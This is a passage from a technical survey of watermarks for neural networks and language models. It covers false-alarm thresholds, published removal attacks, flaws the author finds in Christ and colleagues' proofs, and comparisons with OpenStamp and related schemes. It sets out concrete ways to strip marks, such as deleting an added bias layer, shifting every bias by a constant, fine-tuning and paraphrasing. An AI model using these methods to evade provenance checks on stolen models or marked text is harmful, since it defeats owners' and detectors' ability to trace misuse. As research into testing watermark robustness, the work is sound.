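Adi and colleagues' rule requires 93 matches. Shafieinejad and colleagues' retrained network matched 20%, so it had lost the mark under that rule but not under the 16-match rule. The 93-match rule almost never leads to a false accusation, but the 16-match rule is much harder to evade.

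The fitted threshold works less well on ImageNet. It is 0.66% there, so a single match out of 100 exceeds it. An innocent network that matches each label with probability one in 1,000 gets at least one match 9.5% of the time, almost double the intended rate.

A false-alarm rate also depends on which innocent objects the owner tests. te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, measured this for mixture-of-experts language models, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. They train three secret experts to favour a secret quarter of the vocabulary. To test a text, the owner runs it through the marked model, finds the positions where a secret expert was active, and counts the favoured tokens that come next. If this count is $H$, and the unmarked model gives the favoured tokens a total probability of $\mu_t$ at position $t$, the score is

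$$Z = \frac{H - \sum_t \mu_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t \mu_t(1-\mu_t)}}.$$

The threshold was first set so that only 1% of the unmarked model's own texts would exceed it. On OLMoE, one of the eight models tested, this threshold flagged 4.7% of human texts and almost as large a share of texts from a different model and from an innocently fine-tuned copy of OLMoE. A threshold was then computed for each of these four kinds of text, and the highest was used. With this rule, average false-alarm rates on new texts of these kinds were at most 1.3%. But the detector still flagged up to 5.5% of innocent texts written by always choosing the most likely next token, which had not been used to set the threshold.

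### What the survey found

On CIFAR-10, attackers could remove each of the eleven marks while losing less than one point of accuracy. On ImageNet, they lost up to three points. The most effective single method was transfer learning, in which the attacker takes a network trained on other pictures and trains it further on the marked network's answers. On CIFAR-10, this removed all ten marks that were in the network itself. The eleventh scheme, DAWN, instead changes some of the answers that an online service returns. On ImageNet, transfer learning alone failed to remove two of the ten, but combining it with softened training labels removed every mark.

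The "entangled" watermark of Jia and colleagues was the hardest to remove on ImageNet. Their method trains the network to represent trigger pictures and ordinary pictures in similar ways, so that removing the watermark should also damage performance on ordinary pictures. Several later schemes use the same idea.

### A weaker mark can still be detectable

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, developed an attack on entangled marks. It trains the stolen network further, in a way that disturbs its behaviour where trigger inputs are likely to be. The attacker has 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and aims to lose no more than about two points of accuracy. The measure of the mark is its success rate, the share of trigger inputs that get the owner's chosen label. The results for four existing marks on CIFAR-10 were as follows, in per cent:

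| Mark | Accuracy: unmarked | Accuracy: marked | Accuracy: stripped | Success rate: unmarked | Success rate: marked | Success rate: stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled | 93.55 | 91.98 | 91.44 | 17.53 | 99.88 | 8.75 |
| Margin-based | 93.55 | 73.77 | 82.50 | 10.00 | 100.00 | 4.00 |
| MEA-Defender | 93.55 | 85.93 | 85.46 | 0.96 | 96.50 | 7.64 |
| Blend | 93.55 | 93.55 | 92.40 | 1.53 | 99.95 | 9.80 |

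Xiao and colleagues report that the attack cut success rates by at least 88.79%. Only the entangled and margin-based marks fell below the rate of an unmarked network, although the paper claims that all of them did. The stripped network gives the chosen label to about 380 of the 5,000 pictures in MEA-Defender's trigger set, compared with about 50 for an unmarked network. The unmarked rate varied by only about 0.2 percentage points over five runs, so an owner who set the threshold at 5% would probably still detect the mark.

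The table also shows how much the choice of reference model matters. The stripped MEA-Defender network is only half a point less accurate than the marked copy, but eight points less accurate than an unmarked network, so it meets a five-point limit on accuracy loss only if the marked copy is the reference. The margin-based mark had lowered accuracy so much that the attack raised it by almost nine points, and the resulting network was still eleven points less accurate than an unmarked one.

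Xiao and colleagues then propose their own mark, which uses a different detection criterion. The owner trains the network to give one label to pictures of several things outside its task. After an attack, the network gives many of these pictures the same second label, so the detector measures the combined share that get either label. In one test, the share with the original label fell from 100% to 19.6%, but the network still represented the pictures as a tight cluster. Someone who checked only the original label might have thought the mark was nearly gone.

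The paper also reports tests on copies that an attacker trained on the marked network's answers and then attacked again. According to the abstract, at least 70.15% of the pictures still got one of the two labels, but the detailed results include a copy with 64.67%. Unmarked networks scored between about 7% and 15%, so the mark would be detectable either way. However, the owner must fix the second label before the test, because picking whichever label is common in the suspect network's answers makes false alarms more likely.

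### The same robot under two criteria

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied software that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*. They put the watermark in the random numbers the software uses to generate each movement, not in its weights, so it isn't strictly a model watermark. But they measured detection, identification and usefulness for the same attacks, which makes it easy to see how the criterion for removal affects the results.

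The owner replaces some of the random starting numbers with numbers computed from a secret key. To test a robot, the owner records its movements, estimates which starting numbers would have produced them, and compares these with the key. The score for one run is the number of standard deviations by which the key's match exceeds the average for 32 decoy keys. The owner adds up the scores from a group of runs, usually 16.

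This gives two tests. *Detection* tests whether the robot carries the owner's mark. *Identification* tests which of 33 possible keys it carries, which an owner who gave each customer a different key would need to know.

Liu and colleagues tested one attacker who had the weights and the detector, and who trained the software to lower the key's score while keeping the robot's movements similar. They tried this on four combinations of software and robot. In the worst case for the owner, identification fell from 0.999 to 0.570 and task success from 82% to 66%, while group detection stayed at 0.999. The owner could still show that the software was theirs, but would fail to identify the customer who leaked it 43% of the time. If the game allows task success to fall by at most ten points, the attacker loses whichever test is used, because task success fell by 16.

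The 0.999 for detection is not a detection rate. It is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random group of marked runs scores higher than a random group of unmarked ones. To get a detection rate, the owner has to choose a false-alarm rate $f$. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, then

$$\text{detection rate} = \Phi\bigl(\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}) - \Phi^{-1}(1-f)\bigr),$$

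where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table uses this formula to give the attacker's chance of winning, with the attack held fixed. The last row uses the measured identification rate.

| Owner's test | False-alarm rate | Attacker wins if 10 points may be lost | Attacker wins if 20 points may be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5% | 0% | 0.3% |
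| Detection | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Detection | 0.1% | 0% | 10% |
| Detection | 0.01% | 0% | 26% |
| Detection | 0.0001% | 0% | 65% |
| Identification | As in the study | 0% | 43% |

The rows with very low false-alarm rates are extrapolations, and they are sensitive to rounding. Any AUC between 0.9985 and 0.9995 rounds to 0.999, so rounding alone could put the 65% anywhere from 54% to 71%. Such low rates are still relevant because, at a false-alarm rate of $f$, a forger who tries random keys needs about $1/f$ guesses before one passes, which is only 1,000 at a rate of 0.1%. Liu and colleagues therefore also consider thresholds for one in a million and one in a billion.

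Actual false-alarm rates can also differ from the intended ones. For this software and robot, a threshold meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate flagged 2.4% of unmarked groups before any attack.

The allowed loss also needs to be defined as either percentage points or a share of the original success rate. A fall from 82% to 66% is 16 points, or 19.5% of the original rate, so a limit of "18%" would allow it on the first reading and forbid it on the second. The definition needs to specify the baseline as well, because the same marked software succeeded in only 53% of runs in the study's main evaluation, and the attacked robot's 66% would be an improvement on that.

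In another combination, a cruder attack reduced detection more. The attacker left the software unchanged and either heavily smoothed the robot's movements or added jitter to them. The robot still succeeded about 95% of the time, but the owner detected the mark less than 20% of the time at a 1% false-alarm rate, even with 64 runs. Under the strongest jitter, the AUC was still 0.85 even though the detection rate was only 17%.

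With milder smoothing, the detection rate was 69% from 16 runs and practically 100% from 64. Whether an attack counts as successful can therefore also depend on how many runs of the suspect model the owner can observe.

### When measures of quality disagree

Task success is a natural measure for a robot, but language models have no single task. Researchers often use perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a separate reference model. If that model gives the $t$-th token probability $q_t$, the perplexity of $T$ tokens is

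$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln q_t\Bigr).$$

Text with higher perplexity is less predictable and often, but not always, worse. A model that favours unusual synonyms has higher perplexity even if all its answers are right. Perplexity can also be very low for a model that repeats one sentence forever, because the next word is easy to guess.

te Lintelo and colleagues found the two kinds of measure pulling in opposite directions. Across eight models, their mark raised perplexity by 14.0% on average but lowered the average score on five benchmarks by only 0.4 points. At a 1% false-alarm target, the detector recognised 92.5% of marked texts from 300 tokens. On OLMoE, ordinary fine-tuning raised perplexity less than the mark did, yet it cost 1.1 points on the benchmarks, compared with 0.2 for the mark. A limit on perplexity would favour the fine-tuned model, and a limit on benchmark scores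 would favour the marked one.

Averaging over benchmarks also hides differences between them. The watermark lowered scores on programming problems by 1.8 points on average, much more than on the other tests. Fine-tuning hardly affected programming scores but lowered school mathematics scores by 3.4 points. With five benchmarks, a five-point loss in programming alone lowers the average by only one point, but a thief who wants a coding assistant would surely notice the larger loss.

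Image classifiers have the same problem. Lukas and colleagues point out that forgetting an entire ImageNet class lowers average accuracy by only about 0.1 points. Their networks were about 75% accurate, so a model stripped of its watermark could forget about 66 of the 1,000 classes and stay within the five-point limit on accuracy loss.

Agreement with the marked network can also be a misleading measure of a copy's accuracy. Xiao and colleagues trained a copy on the answers of the network with the margin-based mark. The copy agreed with that network on 87% of test pictures but was right on only 71%, because the marked network was often wrong.

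One of te Lintelo and colleagues' attacks disables some of the experts that might carry the mark. To avoid choosing a convenient measure afterwards, they decided before the test that the attack would count as a removal if detection fell below 50% and the benchmark loss was no larger than that of ordinary fine-tuning, which was 1.1 points for OLMoE and 1.3 for DeepSeek, another of their models.

Disabling half of the candidate experts left detection at 62% for OLMoE and 55% for DeepSeek, and already lowered performance by 1.8 points. Disabling three quarters reduced detection to 43% and 35%, and lowered performance by 3.5 and 3.8 points. Neither attack meets the criterion. Under the five-point limit from 2021, however, disabling three quarters of the candidates would count as a removal on both models. Perplexity rose by 89% and 76%, so the attack might not count as a removal if perplexity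 were also limited.

Rewriting each text with a second language model reduced detection to 35% for OLMoE and 57% for DeepSeek, without changing the stolen model. If the game allows the attacker to submit the rewriter together with the model, this arguably meets the 50% condition for OLMoE. The attacker then has to run the second model on every text the first one generates.

### From tested attacks to all attackers

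Researchers often plot the remaining quality against the remaining detection rate for each strength of an attack. The owner hopes that no point on this curve combines high quality with low detection. But the curve gives only a lower bound on what attackers can do, because it includes only attacks that have already been tried. A better attack could still achieve that combination.

In the survey by Lukas and colleagues, Uchida's watermark in the weights survived every attack that modified the weights except one they designed for that kind of watermark. On CIFAR-10, DAWN survived every attack except one they designed for it. Without these two attacks, both schemes would have appeared considerably more robust.

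A mark's measured robustness depends on which existing attacks a paper tests. Xiao and colleagues tried eight earlier removal methods on the entangled mark. Four left its success rate above 95%, so a paper that tested only those four could have reported near-perfect robustness. Three others cut the rate to below 24%, and the eighth found nothing to remove. For MEA-Defender and Blend, one of the earlier methods worked better than the new attack. No earlier method worked on all four marks, but a thief who knows which mark the owner used needs only one method that works on it.

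One successful attack within the stated limits can refute a claim of unremovability, while any number of failed attacks leaves others untried. Even for a single attack, a few trials say little about the probability $p$ that it succeeds against a random key. If the attack fails against $n$ independent keys, then with 95% confidence one can say only that

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

This bound is 63% for three keys, the number that te Lintelo and colleagues used per model. It is 45% for the five runs behind each average in the class-feature study, provided each run uses a fresh key. Bringing the bound below 1% takes 299 failures, and $p = 2^{-128}$ would require about $10^{39}$ trials.

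## An attacker who does not know the original weights

Only a proof can show that removal succeeds with negligible probability; failed attacks cannot. Christ and colleagues give a proof for attackers with limited knowledge of the original weights, and it holds regardless of the attacker's computing power. However, it relies on a strong assumption about what the attacker doesn't know, and on a measure of quality that can rate a perfect model below a useless one.

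### The scheme and its weight detector

The game is the general removal game with the original as the reference. The challenger draws the original, a list of $n$ real numbers, from a content distribution $\mathcal{C}$, which determines what the attacker can infer about the original from the marked copy. The attacker's quality loss $L$ may not exceed the allowed loss $\ell(n)$.

For a language model, the list consists of the biases in the last layer, one for each token in the vocabulary. If the rest of the network gives token $t$ the score $a_t$ in some context, the model picks that token with probability

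$$p_t = \frac{e^{a_t+b_t}}{\sum_r e^{a_r+b_r}},$$

where $b_t$ is the token's bias. Raising a bias by 1 multiplies the token's odds against any other token by $e$, or about 2.7.

The owner draws a random number $\Delta_t$ for each token from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\varepsilon$, and releases the biases $b+\Delta$. The list $\Delta$ is the secret key. To test a suspect model with biases $s$, the weight detector uses the key and the original biases, and outputs "marked" if

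$$(s-b)\cdot\Delta \ge \tau\varepsilon^2 n \quad\text{and}\quad \|s-(b+\Delta)\| \le \tfrac12\varepsilon n.$$

The dot product on the left is the detector's score. It is large if the suspect's biases differ from the originals in the same pattern as the noise. A list of biases very far from the original could also score high by chance, and the distance limit on the right is there to prevent that.

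(The printed algorithm has $\varepsilon^2$ instead of $\varepsilon$ in the distance limit, but the proof of soundness uses $\varepsilon$. The printed version would be easy to defeat at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ with a realistic vocabulary, because the distance limit would then be smaller than the allowed loss. An attacker could move past the limit in any direction and still have an acceptable model.)

Christ and colleagues measure quality loss by Euclidean distance, $L(b,s)=\|s-b\|$, and allow a loss of $\ell(n)=\varepsilon n/\sqrt{\log_2 n}$. They tested the scheme on OPT, a family of open language models whose vocabulary has 50,272 tokens according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. With $n = 50{,}272$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\tau = \tfrac12$, the main quantities are:

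| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from original to marked copy | about $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ | 224 |
| Score of the marked copy | about $\varepsilon^2 n$ | 50,272 |
| Score needed for "marked" | $\tau\varepsilon^2 n$ | 25,136 |
| Allowed loss | $\varepsilon n/\sqrt{\log_2 n}$ | 12,720 |
| Detector's distance limit | $\tfrac12\varepsilon n$ | 25,136 |

The attacker's model may therefore be 57 times as far from the original as the marked copy is. This is a loose limit on the attacker, so a proof of unremovability at this loss would be a strong result.

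### The proof as geometry

The proof assumes that after seeing the marked biases, the attacker's beliefs about the original biases (its posterior distribution) follow a normal distribution centred on the marked biases, with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ in every direction. The attacker therefore considers it equally likely, for each token, that the owner raised or lowered the bias.

The original and the marked copy are two points 224 apart. The lists that score exactly 25,136 form a flat boundary, perpendicular to the line joining them and halfway along it. An attacker who knew the original could cross this boundary by moving 112 straight towards the original. The resulting model would be better than the marked copy, since it would be closer to the original.

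The attacker doesn't know which direction leads to the original weights, and in a space with $n = 50{,}272$ dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the right one. A move of length $R$ in a direction chosen without the key goes only $Rg/\sqrt n$ towards the original, where $g$ is a standard normal random number. Even a move of length 12,720 typically covers about 57 of the 112 needed to cross the boundary, and it is as likely to go away from the original as towards it. It crosses the boundary only if $g$ is above 1.98, which happens with probability 2.4%.

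The same result follows from the score. If the attacker moves the marked copy by $u$, the score becomes

$$(\Delta+u)\cdot\Delta = \|\Delta\|^2 + u\cdot\Delta.$$

The first term is about 50,272. The second is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\varepsilon\|u\|$, which is 12,720 here. The score falls below 25,136 only if the second term is almost two standard deviations below its mean.

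An attacker who crosses the boundary with this move also meets the quality condition, because every point on the far side is closer to the original than to the marked copy. So the attacker wins the game with probability 2.4%. No other strategy does better, because a shorter move is less likely to cross, and a longer one ends within 12,720 of the original only if it happens to go even further toward it.

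The definition mentions efficient attackers, but by this argument an attacker with unlimited computing power has the same chance of success, because computation can't reveal a direction about which the attacker has no information. The attacker also can't query a candidate model's quality. Allowing such queries would lead to the impossibility result discussed in the next section.

### The printed theorem allows slightly too much loss

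A winning probability of 2.4% is not negligible, but negligibility concerns large $n$, so one example doesn't settle the matter. The proof in the paper's appendix bounds the attacker's chance of crossing by

$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac n8\left[1-\tau-\frac{\|u\|f}{\varepsilon n}\right]^2\right)+\frac1{2\pi}e^{-f^2/2},$$

where $f$ is a number that the proof may choose. The second term is negligible only if $f$ grows faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$. But the quantity in square brackets has to stay positive, so $f$ must be below $(1-\tau)\varepsilon n/\|u\|$. Both conditions can hold only if the attacker's move is of smaller order than $\varepsilon n/\sqrt{\log n}$.

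The theorem allows a loss of exactly that order. At $\|u\| = \varepsilon n/\sqrt{\log_2 n}$ and $\tau=\tfrac12$, $f$ can be at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{\log_2 n}$, and the second term is about $n^{-0.18}/2\pi$. This is inverse polynomial, so the bound isn't negligible. The appendix shows that smaller moves almost never succeed. This implies only that a successful attacker must make a move of at least the same order, but the appendix concludes that the move must be of *larger* order.

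The attacker's actual chance of winning at this loss is about $\Phi(-\tfrac12\sqrt{\log_2 n})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is 1.3% with a million biases and still 0.3% with a billion. The theorem is therefore false as stated, at least for $\tau=\tfrac12$.

Removing the square root, so that the allowed loss is $\varepsilon n/\log_2 n$, fixes this by making the attacker's chance negligible. For OPT's vocabulary, the allowed loss falls from 12,720 to about 3,220, and the attacker's chance falls to about three in $10^{15}$. The new allowed loss is still 14 times the distance between the original and the marked copy.

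### Identical models that are far apart

Adding the same constant $c$ to every bias multiplies the numerator and denominator in the formula for $p_t$ by $e^c$. This moves the bias vector a distance of $c\sqrt n$ but leaves every probability the same.

An attacker can use this to make the move that succeeds 2.4% of the time, which is to add 56.7 to every bias. This moves the marked copy by about 12,710, just under the allowed loss. If the noise sums to a sufficiently negative number, the copy crosses the boundary, and the weight detector outputs "not marked" for a model that behaves exactly like the stolen one.

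With a constant of 113, the attacker's move is about 25,340 long. This exceeds the detector's distance limit of 25,136, so the detector always outputs "not marked". The attacker still doesn't win the formal game, because the Euclidean loss is twice the allowed amount, even though none of the model's answers have changed. The theorem holds against this attack only because that loss wrongly counts the model as ruined.

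Euclidean distance can reject a model that works perfectly, but it can also be much too lenient. In Christ and colleagues' experiments, extra random noise with a standard deviation of 2 reduced the quality of marked text to zero at $\varepsilon=1$. That model is only about 500 from the original, well within the allowed loss, so it still counts as acceptable.

The shift also causes false alarms. Adding 112 to every bias of the *unmarked* original keeps it within the distance limit and gives it a score of 112 times the sum of all the noise. This score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 25,100, so it exceeds the threshold about 16% of the time. The percentage stays about the same for larger vocabularies if the shift grows with $\sqrt n$, so the weight detector isn't sound in the paper's sense, which requires a negligible false-alarm rate for every fixed list. The proof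 of soundness takes the squared length of the noise to be around $\varepsilon^2n^2$, but it is only around $\varepsilon^2n$.

Lowering both the distance limit and the allowed loss would fix this. With an allowed loss of 3,220 and a distance limit of 3,500, the probability that any given fixed list causes a false alarm would be at most one in a trillion.

The owner centres the biases in the weight detector by subtracting the average from $s-b$ and from $\Delta$, so adding a constant to every bias changes neither the score nor the distance. The quality loss should use centred biases too. The theorem hardly changes, because centring removes only one of 50,272 dimensions.

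Other changes can move the biases $b$ without affecting the output. Some networks add an adjustable vector $v$ to the input of the last layer, which then multiplies the result by a matrix $W$. An attacker can add any vector $d$ to $v$ and subtract $Wd$ from the biases, and the two changes cancel. To defeat this, the owner would have to compare $b+Wv$ instead of the biases alone. Christ and colleagues' theorem considers only changes to the biases, so it doesn't cover this attack.

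### What the attacker must not know

The assumption about the attacker's beliefs fails for most open models, because they have no output biases. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenMarkX* that the standard code for LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral switches these biases off, so an owner who wants to use the scheme has to add a bias layer. Anyone who looks at the released model can see the extra layer and knows that every original bias was zero.

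The attacker deletes the layer and recovers the original model exactly, with no loss of quality. This takes almost no computing power and no data. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that no prominent open architecture has a bias in its last layer, so they consider the mark not durable on current models.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes an attacker who is unsure about the original. But even when the original does have output biases, the attacker usually knows something about them. Suppose it can predict each original bias with a typical error of $\sigma$. Combining this prediction with the marked copy gives a best guess that lies, on average,

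$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2}$$

of the way back from the marked copy to the original. If $\sigma=\varepsilon$, the best guess is halfway, right on the boundary. If $\sigma$ is any smaller, the best guess counts as unmarked, and it is also closer to the original than the marked copy is. The posterior in the theorem corresponds to an infinite $\sigma$, or no prior knowledge at all.

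A large allowed loss makes it even harder to justify assuming that the attacker doesn't know the original weights, because the attacker could set all the biases to zero without knowing them. The zeroed biases don't depend on the key, and the change is within the allowed loss of 12,720 as long as the original biases have a typical size below 56.7. A bias of 56.7 multiplies a token's odds by about $4\times10^{24}$, and it is hard to see how a working language model could have thousands of biases that large. Under the repaired loss of 3,220, the limit is a typical size of 14.4, or a factor of 1.7 million. Real biases are very probably smaller than that too, in which case the attacker wins the formal game by erasing them. The Euclidean loss doesn't measure whether the model would still write good text afterward.

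*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) avoids adding a removable layer by putting the noise into weights that the model already has. Its detector calculates how a small change in each of those weights would affect the probability of a text, and tests whether these effects correlate with the secret noise. Christ and colleagues state their result about the weight detector for any list of real numbers, so the same geometry would apply to these weights. The result would still require that the attacker can't predict the original weights. An attacker who has them can use the original model instead. The approach therefore can't protect a lightly modified version of a public model, because the public weights are already a very good guess at the modified model's weights before the noise was added.

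### Can the text detector work under the same assumption?

The text detector outputs "marked" if the total noise of a passage's distinct tokens reaches a threshold that depends on how many distinct tokens there are. Constant shifts don't affect the detector's output because they leave the text unchanged.

Suppose, as an ideal case, that the original model assigns many tokens roughly equal probability. The marked model multiplies the odds of each by $e^{\Delta_t}$, so tokens with positive noise become more likely, and the noise of a chosen token averages about $\varepsilon^2$, compared with 0 for ordinary text. With $T$ distinct tokens, the total noise for marked text is about $\varepsilon\sqrt T$ standard deviations above the total for ordinary text, or five standard deviations when $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $T=100$. The signal is weaker in practice because grammar or context often leaves the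 model little choice, and a token it would have picked anyway gives no evidence of the mark.

Christ and colleagues' theorem about this detector uses a different closeness condition, which has two parts. In at least a constant share of positions, all the plausible tokens must have similar probabilities under the attacker's model, and the original model must give each of them at least a constant fraction of the probability that the attacker's model does. This condition compares the models' outputs rather than their weights, which makes it a better measure of quality than Euclidean distance. The theorem covers only attackers who change nothing but the biases. Christ and colleagues argue informally that an attacker who changed other weights could use the resulting model to learn how to change the biases, but they leave the proof to future work.

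The theorem also keeps the assumption that the attacker's beliefs are centred on the marked copy, and this leads to a contradiction:

1. Suppose the attacker leaves the marked copy alone and uses it to write a passage.
2. The passage depends only on the marked weights, the prompt and the random choices made during sampling. The attacker knows all of these.
3. According to the assumed posterior, even someone who knows all of this should think that each token's noise is as likely to be negative as positive.
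4. The total noise of the tokens in the passage therefore has a mean of zero, just as it does for a passage by somebody else.
5. So the detector almost never flags the passage, although the theorem concludes that it almost always does.

The proof mistakenly replaces $1/q_t$, where $q_t$ is the original model's probability for the token, with the same upper bound for every token. This is valid for tokens with positive noise but reverses the inequality for tokens with negative noise. The step matters because all of the signal in the proof comes from the connection between $q_t$ and the noise.

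The text detector works in experiments, so real attackers must know more than the theorem assumes. If the marked model uses some tokens more than ordinary writing does, those tokens probably have positive noise. The owner can measure this excess precisely with the key, but an attacker can estimate it by comparing the model's text with ordinary text, and then lower the biases of the overused tokens. The better the attacker can predict how often the original model would have used each token, the more of the mark it can remove.

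*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) raises a similar concern. The scheme favours the same tokens in every context, much like text watermarks that use a fixed list of favoured tokens. Attackers have already reverse-engineered some of those watermarks.

A proof for the text detector would therefore need to describe the attacker's beliefs more realistically. It would have to assume that the attacker can learn something about the noise from the model's output, and show that this knowledge isn't enough to remove the mark.

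### The OPT experiments

Christ and colleagues watermarked two OPT models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and had them write stories, essays and code of up to 300 tokens. They counted only responses with at least 20 distinct tokens. On the smaller model, the text detector found at least 80% of watermarked responses when $\varepsilon$ was 0.5 or more. A simpler detector, which counts tokens with positive noise but ignores the size of the noise, did considerably worse.

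Another language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored the quality of responses out of 100. Unmarked text averaged about 60. Unlike the loss in the theorem, these scores reflect the quality of the text, but they come from a single automated judge and 60 responses per noise level.

The attacker in these experiments added more random noise to the biases of the larger model. The extra noise had a standard deviation of one, two or five times $\varepsilon$:

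- At one times $\varepsilon$, the detection rate stayed above 80% for $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.6.
- At two times $\varepsilon$, quality reached zero at $\varepsilon=1$, while the detection rate was still at least 50%.
- At five times $\varepsilon$, quality was nearly zero from $\varepsilon=0.6$ upwards, and detection mostly failed because the model repeated itself so much that few responses had 20 distinct tokens.

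Even the largest of these attacks should barely change the weight detector's score. For $\varepsilon=1$, noise of five times $\varepsilon$ moves the biases by about 1,120 in a random direction, which typically changes the score of 50,272 by about 2%. The text detector fails at much lower noise because it needs varied text, so the weight detector's guarantee is little evidence of how well the mark survives in the model's writing.

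Random noise is also a poor test of the assumption about the attacker's knowledge, because it ignores what an attacker could learn about the original weights from the architecture, the size of typical biases or the frequencies of tokens. Christ and colleagues also tried replacing random tokens in the finished text. The watermark survived a moderate number of replacements, but this attack doesn't change the model.

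### Comparison with OpenStamp

Bakshi and colleagues compared the bias scheme, with $\varepsilon=0.8$, with their own scheme, OpenStamp, on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. OpenStamp changes the existing weights of the last layer, so there is no added layer to delete. It uses 254 secret lists, each with about a quarter of the vocabulary, and the context determines which mixture of lists the model favours. This makes the favoured tokens harder to work out from the output. The table shows the percentage of marked texts that each scheme's detector found at a false-alarm rate of 1%, or 0.1% for Python code.

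| Test | Bias scheme, Llama | OpenStamp, Llama | Bias scheme, Mistral | OpenStamp, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News text, model unchanged | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| News text, weights rounded to 4 bits | 99.4 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| News text, paraphrased by another model | 72.4 | 90.7 | 71.5 | 79.1 |
| News text, after instruction training | 96.5 | 100.0 | 93.9 | 99.8 |
| Answers to instructions, after instruction training | 70.7 | 69.9 | 58.9 | 45.4 |
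| Python code, model unchanged | 72.0 | 92.3 | 59.9 | 84.2 |

OpenStamp did better on paraphrased text and code, but after the model was trained to follow instructions, the bias scheme did at least as well on the model's answers to them. A mark that favours the same tokens everywhere may carry over better to new kinds of text, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. When the two marks affected perplexity about equally on Llama, OpenStamp's detection rate was at least 99.9% and the bias scheme's was about 87%.

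Part of OpenStamp's advantage comes from its detector, which compares the probability of a text under the marked model with its probability under the original. For the bias scheme, the logarithm of this ratio for a single token is

$$\Delta_t - \log\sum_r q_r e^{\Delta_r}.$$

The first term is what Christ and colleagues' text detector adds up, and the second is a correction for the context. If the original model was almost certain to choose token $t$, the two terms nearly cancel, so the token adds almost no random noise to the total. When Bakshi and colleagues used this detector on texts from the bias scheme, the detection rate at a 0.1% false-alarm rate rose from 96.6% to 100% on Llama and from 97.9% to 100% on Mistral. But the owner has to run the network on every suspect text, whereas the simpler detector only needs a table of random numbers.

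The comparison didn't include deleting the added bias layer, which would have completely removed the bias scheme's mark from both models. The scheme's good results therefore apply only to people who modify the model without trying to remove that layer.

OpenStamp has no proof of unremovability, and it depends on the original weights staying secret. Bakshi and colleagues say that it doesn't suit models whose original weights are already public, because an attacker could subtract the original last-layer weights from the marked ones and recover the whole mark. To show that an attacker without the original would struggle, they replaced the last layer's weights with random ones and retrained that layer. After 800 million tokens, perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the marked model. This rules out one crude attack, but an attacker who starts from the stolen weights has a much easier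 task.

An attacker can fine-tune a marked model without knowing the key or the original weights. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned marked models on about 60 million tokens of ordinary web text, and detection rates fell for every scheme they tested, though OpenStamp's fell least. Xue and colleagues also tested fine-tuning on their own method, OpenMark, which trains a mark into all of a model's weights. At a 1% false-alarm rate, its detection rate on LLaMA-3-8B fell from 92% to 17% after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics. Perplexity fell from 4.2 to 3.6, the same as for the original unmarked model, so by that measure fine-tuning also undid the damage caused by the mark.

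Blending the marked weights with the original ones is even more effective against many marks, but the attacker in Christ and colleagues' game doesn't have the original weights. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) simulate such blends while they train the mark, which raises detection rates after one common type of merge by 25 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning still weakens their marks, reducing detection rates from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the subject of the fine-tuning, and to between 28% and 40% on other subjects. Ordinary training data is enough to do this because it contains information about how an unmarked model would write, which the theorem assumes the attacker lacks.

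## An attacker who can judge the quality of outputs

An attacker who knows nothing about a model's original weights may still be able to judge the quality of its outputs. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman et al., 2023) proves that, under two assumptions, this ability is enough to erase any watermark from generated text or images.

Their game covers a single output. The attacker receives a prompt and one marked response, and must produce another response to the same prompt. Winning yields one unmarked response, but the model is still marked, and the owner can test its next response for the mark. An attacker who wins a removal game for models can generate as many unmarked responses as it wants. The output game also covers marks added by the sampling code.

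### Strong watermarks

Let $Q(x,y)$ be a number between 0 and 1 that says how good $y$ is as a response to the prompt $x$. The marked model answers $x$ with $y$, and the attacker turns $y$ into $y'$. The attacker breaks the scheme with probability $\epsilon$ if, for every model and every prompt,

$$\Pr[\text{the detector outputs "not marked" on } y' \text{ and } Q(x,y') \ge Q(x,y)] \ge \epsilon.$$

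A *strong* watermark is one that no efficient attacker can break with more than a small probability. To count as a break, the attacker's output must be at least as good as the marked response, although Zhang and colleagues note that one could allow a small loss of quality. A *weak* watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as edits to a limited share of the words.

$Q$ measures how well a response fits the prompt, not how similar it is to $y$. A student who wants to pass off a watermarked essay as original work can therefore use any unwatermarked essay that would get the same grade, even if it isn't a paraphrase of the first.

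This choice matters for marks in the meaning of a text, such as the names and events in a story. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) argues that such marks are hard to remove, because an attacker who sees only the output can't tell which parts of its meaning the prompt required. But Zhang and colleagues' attacker also has the prompt, so it can rename every character that the prompt doesn't mention.

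*CLUE-MARK* (2024) includes a short theorem that no sound and undetectable mark can survive every change that preserves quality. If nobody can detect marks without the key, an image marked with a different key is just as good as the original. Swapping one for the other preserves quality, so the detector would have to flag the new image for the mark to survive, but soundness requires it not to. The swap requires an attacker who can already generate equally good images, whereas Zhang and colleagues' attacker can be much weaker than the marked model.

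### Why two abilities are enough

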